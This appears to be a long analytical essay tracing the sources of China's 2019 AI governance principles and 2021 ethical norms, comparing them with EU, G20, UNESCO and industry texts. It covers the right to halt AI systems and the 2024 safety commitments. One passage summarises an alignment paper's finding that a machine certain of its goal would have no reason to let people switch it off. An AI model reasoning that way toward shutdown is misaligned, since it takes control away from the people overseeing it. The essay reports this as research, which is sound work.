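| Harmony and friendliness | AI that serves humanity's common well-being, conforms to human values and ethics, and promotes "human-machine harmony"; protection of "societal security" and people's rights; no abuse or malicious use | Well-being; human rights and democratic values |
| Fairness and justice | Equal opportunity; protection of stakeholders' rights and interests; no bias in data, algorithms, products or applications | Non-discrimination, equality, fairness, social justice |
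| Inclusion and sharing | Environmentally friendly AI; smaller gaps between regions; help for disadvantaged groups; no data or platform monopolies | Inclusive growth, less inequality, protection of nature; nothing on monopolies |
| Respect for privacy | A right to know and to choose; limits at each stage of handling personal data; a way to revoke consent | "Privacy and data protection", without details |
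| Safety/security and controllability | Transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable systems that gradually become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy; greater robustness | Transparency, explainability, robustness, security, safety, traceability |
| Shared responsibility | Obedience to laws, ethics and standards; clear responsibilities for developers, users and others; notice of risks | Accountability; disclosure to the people affected |
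| Open collaboration | Exchange across disciplines and borders; an international framework based on broad consensus, with "full respect" for each country's principles and practices | Consensus-driven global technical standards |
| Agile governance | Promote innovation while finding and resolving risks; apply the principles over a product's whole life cycle; study risks from more advanced AI | "Agile transition" from research to deployment; life cycle |

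The overlap is large, but it is weak evidence that the committee drew on the G20 text. The science minister had said in May that the committee was already drafting, and dozens of other lists covered the same subjects. The committee could have drawn instead on the EU guidelines of April, which also deal with robustness, traceability and auditability, or on the 2017 plan, in which the government had called for a way to trace AI decisions and assign responsibility for them.

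The G20 text refers to democratic values and internationally recognised labour rights, but the Chinese principles mention neither. The G20 text also says that people harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge the outcome. The Chinese text gives them a right to know about the risks but no way to contest a decision. The G20 principles have no counterpart to the Chinese principle that AI be "controllable", or to the demand to respect each country's own practices, a familiar position in Chinese diplomacy.

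### Party phrases and foreign phrases

The domestic sources are much easier to identify. By the tests of rare wording and shared structure, the principles plainly borrow from Chinese documents. The committee's opening sentence describes AI as showing cross-domain integration, human-machine cooperation and open collective intelligence, three phrases that the State Council used in the same order in its 2017 plan. The aim of "safe, reliable and controllable" AI also appears in the plan, and MERICS traces "healthy development" to a call by Xi Jinping in 2018. The principle on inclusion and sharing asks for green, coordinated, inclusive and shared development. All of these adjectives except "inclusive" come from the five "development concepts" that the Party adopted in 2015 (innovative, coordinated, green, open and shared).

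English translations obscure some of the principles' meaning. New America's translation and the official English version, the committee's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), both refer to developers "respecting human rights". The Chinese text uses 人类权益, roughly "the rights and interests of humans", rather than 人权, the standard term for human rights. MERICS warned European readers that the reference to human rights did not imply support for liberal democratic values, but did not mention that the Chinese text lacks the standard term. The official version also translates the phrase for "societal security" as "social security", which English readers might take to mean pensions. MERICS interprets the phrase as maintaining stability and putting collective well-being, as the Party defines it, ahead of individual freedoms.

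The strongest case for a foreign source is the eighth principle, "agile governance". The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, launched an initiative with that name in January 2018. Its white paper that April, *Agile Governance* (2018), defined the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and added that policymaking was increasingly a multistakeholder effort. Fourteen months later, the official English version of the Chinese principle stated that AI governance should be "adaptive and inclusive" and should engage with multiple stakeholders. The Chinese original has none of these words and refers instead to better technical methods, management mechanisms and governance systems.

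Whoever prepared the English version apparently knew the Forum's definition, or something very close to it, and used it for foreign readers. They also changed a general phrase about sustainable development into a reference to the UN's goals. The Forum had several possible channels into the committee, including Lee and a centre in China. The World Economic Forum's page *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution China* describes work on "practical tools for agile governance".

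Xue gave a somewhat different account in mid-2026 to the podcast host Kuo, in *Agile Governance*. He said the idea was to learn from other spheres, such as industry. He argued that technology changes before experts and stakeholders can finish reviewing a comprehensive regulation, so regulators must move fast and give up trying to cover everything. He also said they should stop playing cat and mouse with the companies they regulate. Kuo introduced him as one of the architects of the concept in Chinese policymaking. This is compatible with the label having come from abroad and Xue and others having then developed the approach in China. The borrowed idea is about how to regulate and has little to do with ethics or alignment.

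### The clause on more advanced AI

The eighth principle ends by committing to keep researching and anticipating the risks of "more advanced AI" (更高级人工智能), so that AI always develops in ways that benefit humanity. The official English version translates the phrase as "higher level of AI". The committee's wording is broader than that of the Beijing principles, which named AGI and superintelligence, and could cover even an improved chatbot.

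Zeng drew attention to the clause at the time, saying that the principles dealt with AI's long-term development and proposed forecasting research, according to China Economic Review. The clause keeps the phrase "potential risks" (潜在风险) and the aim of lasting benefit from the Beijing text, so Zeng's earlier draft is its most likely source. Any influence from the Asilomar principles was therefore probably indirect. Like the Beijing text, the clause omits Asilomar's requirements for self-improving systems and catastrophic risks.

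The wording may be milder partly because committee members disagreed. Li Renhan told China Daily the day after the release that AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" and that regulators should leave room for growth. This explanation is a guess, as no record of the committee's discussions explains the change. The clause's position fits Li's view fairly well because it comes at the end of a principle that begins with respect for the "natural laws" of AI development.

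### From principles to norms

*China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says* (Dou, 2020) reports Xue's claim in June 2020 that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the principles, but it names none of the companies. Xue also said companies should collect less user data and protect it better. Gao Qiqi added that the world had not yet reached a consensus on AI governance.

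On 25 September 2021 the committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which were much more specific than its 2019 principles about who should do what. The science ministry's announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), describes special research, concentrated drafting and a round of consultation. Article 3 of the 25 sets six general requirements: enhance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness, strengthen accountability, and improve ethical literacy. Under the last, people should learn about AI ethics and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

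Eighteen specific norms follow, in four groups. The full English text in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes these:

- Those who manage AI, including officials who write policy and supervise companies, should practise agile governance, monitor risks, set up early warnings and keep within the limits of their powers.
- Researchers and developers should refuse work that violates ethics, improve the quality of their data, strengthen ethics review and make systems verifiable and predictable as well as transparent.
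- Suppliers must tell users when a product uses AI, explain its functions and limits, and offer a simple way to leave the AI mode. They should also prepare emergency measures and plans for compensating losses.
- Users should assess a product before using it, respect other people's right not to use AI, and report security flaws and gaps in the law. They must not use AI to endanger national security or harm the public interest.

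The most surprising article, on official power, tells managers of AI to respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, and forbids the improper use of power against their legal rights. Nothing in the 2019 principles was aimed so clearly at the state. But the norms give citizens no one to complain to. Three months before the norms, MERICS had noted that China's new data rules restrained companies but left the government almost free to collect personal data for public security.

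CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out that the norms specify no enforcement or punishments. Article 23 makes the committee responsible for interpreting them and guiding their implementation, and Article 24 invites ministries, companies and universities to write more detailed versions. AGORA lists the text as "proposed" and not yet enacted, although Article 25 put it into effect on the day of publication. Regulators later made some of the same demands binding through other rules. Since March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to tell users when they use them and let users switch them off. In 2026 the industry ministry and others issued measures requiring ethics review.

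### The right to stop an AI system

Under the 2021 norms' requirement on controllability, people have full power to make their own decisions. They may refuse an AI service, and they may withdraw from an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. AI must always remain under human control. The 2019 principles had called for "controllable" systems but did not specify who would control them or how.

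CSET translates the last of these rights as a right to "terminate" a system. AGORA's text uses "suspend", which is closer to the original Chinese (中止). The committee gives this right to "humans" (人类) without saying which humans. A person can switch off a chatbot on their own phone, but it is hard to believe that any resident could halt the AI system that runs a city's traffic lights. Suppliers need only be ready to help "relevant" parties intervene in accordance with the law.

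The translation in AGORA, which comes from the website of Zeng's own research centre, uses the phrase "meaningful human control" for AI, but the Chinese text has no equivalent of "meaningful". The phrase is well known from the international debate on autonomous weapons, so this is another case where the English version of a committee text is closer to foreign usage than the original. The translation also uses "self-censorship" where the Chinese means that developers should review their own work.

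The EU guidelines of 2019 are a plausible source for the right to stop. Their section on human oversight covers the choice not to use an AI system in a particular situation, and their checklist for developers includes a question on whether they have provided a "stop button" or a safe way to abort an operation. The G20 text mentions only a "capacity for human determination". The right also had a Chinese precedent in the Beijing principles, under which people should be able to leave a service. The match with the EU guidelines is in content, with no distinctive wording in common, so it is moderate evidence at best.

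### Where the 2021 wording came from

The clearest influence on the norms is Chinese data law. Article 11 covers data "collection, storage, use, processing, transmission, provision, disclosure", which are the same seven steps, in the same order, as in the Data Security Law of June 2021's definition of data handling. The norms' four standards for handling personal information (legality, propriety, necessity and good faith) match those in the Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature passed five weeks before the norms came out. That law resembles the EU's data protection regulation in many ways, so some European ideas may have reached the norms through it.

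The Party's vocabulary is more prominent in the 2021 norms than in the 2019 principles. The norms include calls for a greater "sense of gain" and "sense of happiness" among the people, both stock phrases of the Xi period, and for "bottom-line thinking", Xi's term for preparing for the worst case. They also begin with the slogan "people-centred", but the same sentence includes 人权 (human rights), a term the committee left out in 2019.

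UNESCO's work on AI ethics may explain that change. Its member states had asked for an international text on the subject in November 2019, and negotiators approved the wording of UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) on 25 June, three months before the norms. The draft anchors AI in human rights, states that a machine can never replace ultimate human responsibility, and includes a principle on awareness and literacy. The Chinese norms make humans "the ultimately responsible entities" and add ethical literacy to the general requirements, neither of which was in the 2019 principles. Zeng was the Chinese member of the expert group that prepared UNESCO's first draft. A connection is likely given the shared author and close dates, but ideas could have moved in either direction. Calling UNESCO's text Western would also be misleading.

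Neither committee text shows signs of drawing on alignment research. The Chinese norm gives people permission to stop a system, on the assumption that the system will stop. "The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 alignment paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, had analysed when a machine would let a person switch it off. In their model, a machine certain of its goal has no reason to allow this if being switched off would prevent it from reaching the goal, but a machine unsure what the person wants has a reason to comply, because it can treat the attempt to switch it off as useful information.

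The committee had the relevant knowledge. Huang Tiejun co-authored the 2020 survey by Wu and colleagues that discussed reward hacking and research on the safety of human-level AI. Even so, the 2021 norms dropped the 2019 clause on more advanced AI and kept only a general instruction to assess "potential risks". Western governments were seldom more explicit at the time, but Britain's National AI Strategy, published three days before the norms, said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously.

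Xue became publicly involved with such risks later. In May 2024, Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (2024) announced that he had co-written a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and others. By July 2026, when he still chaired the committee, he was calling loss of control the most concerning category of AI risk. In an interview translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems and avoid a stage in which AI improves itself without human engineers.

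## Studies that compare Chinese and Western principles

Some researchers compare Chinese and Western principles by reading two or three documents closely, while others count the themes in dozens of them. Nearly all find many of the same values on both sides, but they disagree about what the shared words mean and whether Chinese culture explains the differences.

### Fung and Etienne on the Chinese and EU texts

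Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared the science ministry committee's eight principles of 2019 with the seven requirements in the EU guidelines. Pascale Fung directs an AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Their table lines up the two lists like this:

| Chinese principle | EU requirement in the same row |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | Societal and environmental well-being |
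| Fairness and justice | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Inclusion and sharing | Human agency and oversight |
| Respect for privacy | Privacy and data governance |
| Safety/security and controllability | Technical robustness and safety |
| Shared responsibility | Transparency |
| Open collaboration | Accountability |
| Agile governance | None |

Fung and Etienne reordered the EU requirements to produce these rows, so they presumably meant each row as a pair, but only half of the pairs match. Accountability most obviously corresponds to shared responsibility, not to open collaboration. The committee put transparency under its principle on safety and controllability, which is also its principle closest to human oversight. With these matches, all seven EU requirements have a Chinese counterpart, and the overlap is larger than the table suggests.

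They mainly argue that the similar words serve different aims. They read the Chinese principles as promoting good practice and the EU requirements as preventing harm. Under the EU guidelines, AI development "must be fair", whereas the committee wanted to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". The EU "requires processes to be transparent", while the committee wanted transparency to improve continuously. On fairness, the EU guidelines name groups of people, for example by gender, ethnicity or disability, but the Chinese text focuses more on gaps between regions, the upgrading of whole industries and data monopolies.

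Fung and Etienne explain this by culture and history. In their view, the Confucian ideal is government for the people by virtuous and able leaders, with self-discipline from everyone else. European thinkers since the Enlightenment have tried to free individuals from the power of the state, and the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century gave Europeans more reason to fear it. Chinese citizens therefore trust the state to guide AI and are satisfied with gentle guidelines, while Europeans want strict conditions before they will call AI "trustworthy". Films such as *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix* added to Western distrust, while the Chinese public tended to see robots as helpers.

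The wording does not support so strong a conclusion. Both texts are voluntary, so neither the European "must" nor the Chinese "as much as possible" binds developers. The committee also set out firm duties for suppliers in its norms of September 2021, and Confucian heritage is very unlikely to have weakened in two years. A simpler explanation is that the committee wrote a general statement first and added the duties later.

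Fung's shorter article that November, *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, added a contrast on safety. The Chinese guidelines called for safety to be "improved continuously", while the EU called for a "fall back plan" because it saw loss of control as irreversible. By then, the Chinese norms included a right to halt an AI system and a duty on suppliers to prepare emergency measures. Fung and Etienne also claim that the Chinese approach deals with what AI is doing and not with what it might become. This overlooks the committee's 2019 promise to study the risks of more advanced AI.

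Fung and Etienne's survey evidence does not fit the Confucian explanation very well either. In a 2020 Pew Research Center poll they cite, 72% of respondents in Singapore and 69% in South Korea thought AI was good for society, compared with 37% in France. But the figure was 67% in India, which has almost no Confucian tradition. It was 65% in Japan, where people trust their government less than Germans do, and which produced *Akira*, an animated film that imagined a ruined, violent future. Fung and Etienne mention Japan themselves and attribute its optimism to long experience with robots in factories and health care.

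Fung and Etienne's claims about privacy are better supported. EU data protection law restrains both companies and governments, whereas in China, they write, the state "retains full access" to personal data. MERICS had already reached much the same view of China's data rules. This important difference comes from law and practice, and comparing the two privacy principles would not reveal it. Fung and Etienne also say that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's access because they trust their government, which is much harder to establish.

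### What the global counts measure

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) grouped the contents of 84 sets of AI guidelines under 11 principles and counted how many documents mentioned each one. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes in 36 influential documents and suggested that these might be the "normative core" of AI ethics, a phrase that Fung and Etienne quote.

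Neither count is a good guide to China today. The list by Jobin and colleagues has 20 documents from the United States, 14 from Britain, four from Japan and none from a Chinese issuer. They accepted only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The Beijing principles came out just weeks before their preprint. The "global convergence" they described was therefore among other countries, mostly rich ones. The terms they grouped under the 11 principles also reflect this, as they include "peace" and "cohesion" but not "harmony".

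Jobin and colleagues were more cautious than many people who cite their numbers. They found that documents listing the same principle differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Some guidelines held developers responsible for what an AI system does, while others named institutions or industry. On transparency, some issuers wanted companies to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose only that they were using AI.

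Chinese researchers built a similar tool. Zeng Yi's 2018 paper introduced Linking AI Principles, an online database that lets users search and compare sets of principles. Zeng and colleagues started with 27 sets: 13 from academic and non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from companies. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. They chose ten topics, such as privacy, safety and accountability, and wrote a short list of keywords for each.
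2. They added related words with the help of word2vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each keyword they went down a list of its nearest neighbours and stopped at the first one that clearly meant something else.
3. They marked a document as covering a topic if any of the words for that topic appeared in it even once.
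4. They ranked the documents by how many of the ten topics they covered.

On this measure, companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, and governments wrote significantly less about accountability than academics did. The government result is weak evidence because it rests on only four texts, none of them Chinese. The only Chinese entry among the 27 was the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which covered eight of the ten topics and was hosted on the website of Zeng's institute. The 2018 data therefore cannot show whether Chinese and Western principles agree.

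The database has since grown to more than 100 documents, including some from Baidu and Tencent. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) returned to it and found "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity". Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that cultures create ethical values together by engaging with one another, and that the shared principles are evidence of this.

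The evidence is thin, because Younas bases the list of ten shared values on an "interpretive reading" of the database's keywords and gives no counts. Six of the ten have the same names as topics that Zeng and colleagues had chosen in advance, and two more, well-being and dignity, were among their keywords for the topic "humanity". Reading the database's keywords would naturally produce many of the categories already used to organize them. Younas also writes that many frameworks now cite or echo others, which is directly relevant to whether frameworks borrow from one another, but names only UNESCO's recommendation in support.

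### A worked example: human control

Zeng and colleagues' method has no separate topic for human oversight. It includes "human control" among its keywords for safety, along with "controllability", "under control", "test" and "verification". If someone applied the method to English versions of the EU guidelines, the 2019 Chinese principles and the 2021 Chinese norms, any use of the phrase "human control" would count toward safety.

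| | EU guidelines (2019) | Chinese principles (2019) | Chinese norms (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that counts | "Technical robustness and safety" | "Controllable" | "Controllability" |
| Covers the topic of safety? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who may intervene? | People who oversee the system, and who may also decide not to use it | Not specified | "Humans", without saying which |
| What should developers or suppliers provide? | A "stop button" or a safe way to abort, according to a checklist question | Systems that gradually become auditable and supervisable | Help for "relevant" parties who intervene in accordance with the law |

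All three texts get the same mark, although their requirements differ. A company could satisfy the 2019 Chinese principle with a system that only its own engineers or a regulator can shut down. A developer who works through the EU checklist must consider the system's operators and whether they can stop it. The 2021 norms go further than either on paper, because they give people a right to halt a system at any time.

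Translation also affects the result. Zeng and colleagues treat safety and security as separate topics, while the Chinese principle uses the single word *anquan* for both. The principle covers one topic if the translator writes "safe and controllable", but two if the translator writes "secure and controllable", because "secure" is close to "security" and "controllable" still counts towards safety. Extra keywords cannot solve this, because the program that suggests them was trained on English news.

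Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that their method had trouble with ambiguous words such as "race", which can refer to competition between countries or to discrimination. "Transparency" might help someone challenge a court's decision or help an engineer find out why a system failed, and they credited the Asilomar principles with separating these two uses. Word counts are still useful for finding documents to compare, but readers can learn very little from them about what the documents require anyone to do.

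### What Chinese scholars worry about and cite

Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, studied the people around the drafting committees. Zhu searched CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, for articles on "AI ethics" published in leading social science journals between 2011 and 2020, and read and classified 262 of them. Privacy was the most common concern, with 99 mentions, followed by equality (95), threats to human agency (88), responsibility (58) and security (50). Nearly half of the security concerns were about national security.

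These results undermine the claim that Chinese people do not care about privacy, and complicate Fung and Etienne's view that people in China have little interest in thinking about existential risk. The topic of agency included questions about whether advanced AI could be a moral agent and what would happen after a "singularity", the point at which AI outgrows human understanding. Some scholars who asked these questions insisted that humans must stay at the centre of ethics, while others argued that Chinese tradition allowed for a different relationship with machines.

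Zhu also recorded which guidelines the articles cited, which provides the best evidence on borrowing in any of these studies. Of the 110 articles that cited any, 43 referred to the EU's data protection regulation, 40 to the EU ethics guidelines, and 37 to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Only 21 cited the science ministry committee's principles. Some authors used the EU guidelines as a standard to follow, while others analysed them as the EU's attempt to set international rules.

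Chinese scholars of AI ethics therefore knew the European texts well by 2020, better than they knew their own government's. This makes it more likely that European ideas influenced the 2021 norms. It is weaker evidence about the 2019 principles, because 289 of the 328 articles in Zhu's original search were published in 2020. The articles provide almost no evidence about alignment research, because only seven of the 262 had an author from the natural or technical sciences, so they include few computer scientists who might have read that research.

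In these articles, scholars criticised Google 41 times and Facebook 32 times, but ByteDance only eight times and Baidu five. They wrote very little about AI systems run by the government, such as facial recognition for surveillance. Fung and Etienne might take this as a sign of trust in the state. Zhu considers whether scholars may have avoided domestic cases to stay out of controversy, or journals may have filtered them out. Zhu quotes an article, which censors later removed, by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, who wrote that neither the public nor the government welcomed critical intellectuals.

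*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, compares 844 articles by authors at Chinese institutions with 598 by authors at EU institutions, published from 2015 to 2024. Jiang used the language model GPT-4o-mini to identify the topics each one discussed. Privacy and human autonomy were leading concerns in both groups. The Chinese articles discussed security and uncontrollable AI more, and more often proposed legislation. The EU articles discussed transparency, fairness and inclusion more, and more often proposed human oversight. Interest in uncontrollable AI was declining among the EU authors.

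Jiang checked the model's answers against 78 hand-labelled articles and found them good enough for about 73% of the combinations of topic and article group. The model did worst on two groups of Chinese articles from 2020 to 2024. The broad pattern may be right, but small measured differences between the regions are weak evidence of real ones.

Jiang attributes the Chinese interest in legislation to trust in a virtuous government, citing Fung and Etienne. But Fung and Etienne had used the same trust to explain why China's principles were soft and left "little room for constraining rules". If trust in government can explain both a preference for law and a preference for gentle guidance, it does not explain much about either.

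### Does "harmony" explain anything?

The cultural argument has lasted partly because authors keep citing one another. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares EU, US and Chinese frameworks, repeats that Western approaches emphasise individual rights while Eastern ones may emphasise collective well-being and social harmony. For this claim it cites two papers from 2020 rather than a Chinese text.

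The best case for a distinctive Chinese contribution rests on harmony. Gal found that most of the ethical issues around AI in Chinese public services were the same as elsewhere, and treated only harmony as an exception. Di Toro traces the concept to a line in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, in which the noble person is in harmony with others but does not conform to them. Di Toro also cites the philosopher Li Chenyang, who describes harmony as a continuing effort to balance differences through "creative tension". On this reading, the committee's "human–computer harmony" is a serious idea about how different kinds of beings can live together.

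MERICS explains Chinese AI ethics through politics. It says that officials, companies, academics and the public all shape these ethics, within a system where the Party sees AI as a core means of achieving its vision of government. It therefore suspects that "harmony" could mean preparing the public for more monitoring.

In *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, Hine and Floridi (2022) take a position between these views. They compared 16 American policy documents with four national and 28 local Chinese ones, using a program to find the words that were unusually frequent in each document compared with the rest. The Chinese texts were more uniform. Seven words were prominent in at least three-quarters of the national documents, while no word was prominent in that share of the American ones. The American texts also focused far more on China than the Chinese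 texts did on America. The full report of a US commission on AI and national security mentioned China 205 times, while only one of the four Chinese national documents mentioned America, eight times.

Hine and Floridi interpret American policy through the Protestant work ethic and Chinese policy through Confucianism. Their word counts do not test this interpretation, and they report no count for "harmony". They also give reasons to doubt the interpretation. They note that the Party's ambition to lead the world in AI fits poorly with Confucianism's inward focus, and that undefined terms such as "human values" let the Party decide what they mean. They cannot reconcile the surveillance and detention of Uyghurs with any interpretation of such values. They also point out that the *Analects* line would support tolerating dissent, which the Party suppresses.

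The committee's principle on harmony protects "societal security" and forbids misuse. If the committee had taken harmony from the *Analects*, one would expect the principle to leave room for disagreement. Its only allowance for difference is the demand for "full respect" for each country's own practices, a standard position in Chinese diplomacy. Hu Jintao's "harmonious society" explains the wording at least as well as Confucius does. However, Di Toro notes that Xi uses the word less than Hu did, so the committee was not simply copying the leading slogan of 2019 when it put harmony first, which favours the Confucian reading.

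Zeng's idea of symbiosis is harder to explain by Party policy. He told the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, that human-centred principles were "somewhat short-sighted", because future AI might become conscious or a moral agent and people would then have to change too. This view contradicts the Party's slogan, "people-centred", which the committee adopted in 2021, and an official would not produce it through ordinary drafting. Chinese philosophy seems to have shaped the text in this case, through Zeng, who took it seriously.

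Even so, the idea also appears outside China. Among the 27 documents that Zeng and colleagues collected, the Montreal Declaration promotes the well-being of "all sentient creatures", and Japan's AI society suggested that an AI could become "a member or a quasi-member of society" if it followed the organization's ethical guidelines. Zeng had read both documents before he led the drafting in Beijing.

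Zhu reports that Zeng, as a member of UNESCO's expert group, proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value for its recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives supported him. Others could not accept "harmony" or "a community with a shared future for mankind", and the final text refers instead to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Part of Zeng's proposal survived in the recommendation's provision that AI should not threaten the coexistence of people, other living beings and nature.

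### Why similarity cannot show borrowing

The Beijing principles match several Western lists about equally well, which makes it hard to identify a source. Of the four lists in the table by Morley and colleagues, the OECD's came out only days before the Beijing principles, which left little time to copy the published version, yet it matches them as well as the older lists do.

The lists also have common sources. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls took four of the five themes in their framework from bioethics and added only explicability, which roughly means that people should be able to understand an AI system. A Chinese committee that started from medical ethics could therefore have arrived at most of the same list without reading any European document on AI.

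A common value such as transparency is weak evidence of copying, and the counts from Jobin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how weak. They found transparency in 73 of 84 documents, so a committee that ignored the EU guidelines and wrote what the average issuer wrote would still have included it with a probability of about 87%. A committee that copied the EU list would have included it with a probability of at most 100%. Finding transparency in the committee's text therefore multiplies the odds of copying by at most 84/73, or about 1.15. The same calculation for all five leading principles gives a factor of about 5 if each choice was independent of the others. The true factor is probably lower because these values tend to appear together.

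A shared value is much stronger evidence of borrowing when the value is rare. Solidarity appeared in only six of the 84 documents, so a match on solidarity could multiply the odds of borrowing by as much as 14. These figures are only illustrative, because the 84 documents influenced one another and nobody has a sample of committees that wrote their principles without reading any others.

Copied passages are even stronger evidence of borrowing. Hine and Floridi searched China's local AI plans for text that closely matched a 2017 national action plan and found 418 substantial matches. Many were stock phrases, but Shenzhen and Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, had both copied a whole passage on health-care research. None of the studies that compare Chinese and Western principles searched for matching text between the two. Such a search would be harder across languages, and drafters usually reword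 the ideas they borrow.

Apparent matches need checking against the Chinese text, even when the value is rare. Jobin and colleagues counted "social security" as a sign of solidarity, one of the rarest values in their sample. The official English version of the 2019 principles misleadingly translates the Chinese term for "societal security" as "social security", so a researcher who relied on it could wrongly credit the committee with endorsing solidarity.

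## Company codes and the industry's 2024 safety commitments

Some Chinese companies had AI principles before the science ministry set up its committee. In May 2018 Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, proposed four: AI must above all be safe and controllable, and it should spread access to technology more equally, help people learn instead of replacing them, and give them more freedom. That September Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, said that AI should be knowable, controllable, available and reliable. The facial-recognition company Megvii followed in July 2019 with rules on lawful use, human supervision, reliability, fairness, accountability and privacy.

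No law required these codes, though the 2017 development plan had called for self-discipline among AI companies. The companies probably had commercial motives too. Megvii published its rules about a month before it applied to sell shares in Hong Kong, when investors were likely to ask how the police used its software. Li and Ma announced theirs at large state-backed conferences, where a company head would want to look responsible in front of officials.

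At the end of May 2019, the AIIA released a draft self-discipline pledge for comment as a common code for the industry. It covered the usual values, including fairness, transparency, privacy and clear responsibility. Companies would also ensure that people could supervise an AI system and quickly take it over if it went out of control. This was more specific than the word "controllable" in the ministry's principles two weeks later.

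CAICT officials led the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that their recommendations became the foundation for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. "Foundation" may be too strong, since Sheehan traced the same rules to a Party instruction and several other sources. Still, a company that signs an AIIA text has some reason to expect that parts of it will become compulsory.

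### The pledges of Seoul and Beijing

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to safety commitments for the most capable AI models. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that now calls itself Z.ai abroad, was the only Chinese one. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists existing good practices and commits each signatory to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

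On 24 December, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, as did Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant and ByteDance's cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. The others were SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. The English text gives DeepSeek's legal name as "DeepQuest", so searching it for "DeepSeek" finds nothing. Moonshot, a start-up whose reasoning model Singer put in the same class as DeepSeek's, was not on the list.

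The table lists the six Chinese commitments beside the closest Seoul promises, with Seoul's paragraph numbers in brackets. Red-teaming means having experts try to make a model misbehave.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Teams and risk management | Name a leader for AI safety; set up specialised teams; set "realistic" risk baselines; manage risk throughout development and deployment (1) | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources (VI); assess risk across the life cycle, including during training where appropriate (I) |
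| Open-source release | Adopt "appropriate" safety measures (1) | Nothing specific |
| Testing | Red-team models before release or update; for large models, concentrate on reasoning and decisions, and on fields such as education, health care, finance and law (2) | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" |
| Data | Detect corrupted training data; encrypt operational data; stop models from leaking secrets (3) | Nothing specific |
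| Infrastructure | Monitor software and hardware; run regular penetration tests; prepare for incidents (4) | Protect unreleased models from theft and insiders; encourage outsiders to report flaws |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures; explain a model's capabilities, fields of use, limits and risks (5) | Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses; show how the commitments are working, except where this would add risk or reveal too much commercially (VII) |
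| Research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots; share the findings (6) | Give priority to research on societal risks; keep improving risk assessment (V) |
| Risk thresholds | None | Define intolerable risk, with examples, and monitor how close a model comes to it (II); explain how safeguards will keep risk below that level (III) |
| Stopping | None | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep it below the thresholds (IV) |
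| Outside scrutiny | General "oversight of all stakeholders" | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing risks and compliance (VIII) |

The two pledges are closest on organisation, testing and disclosure. The AIIA pledge is slightly more concrete about responsibility, because it requires a company to name a leader and not just assign roles. It also covers data and infrastructure more fully. The Seoul commitments include a promise to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, which the AIIA pledge lacks, but China has since addressed this in its labelling rules.

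A "risk baseline" is probably different from a Seoul threshold, which is a level of danger at which the company has to act and, in the extreme case, stop. In computer security, a baseline is normally the minimum protection a system must have. The Chinese pledge calls for baselines that "meet actual needs" but specifies no consequence for a model that falls short of one.

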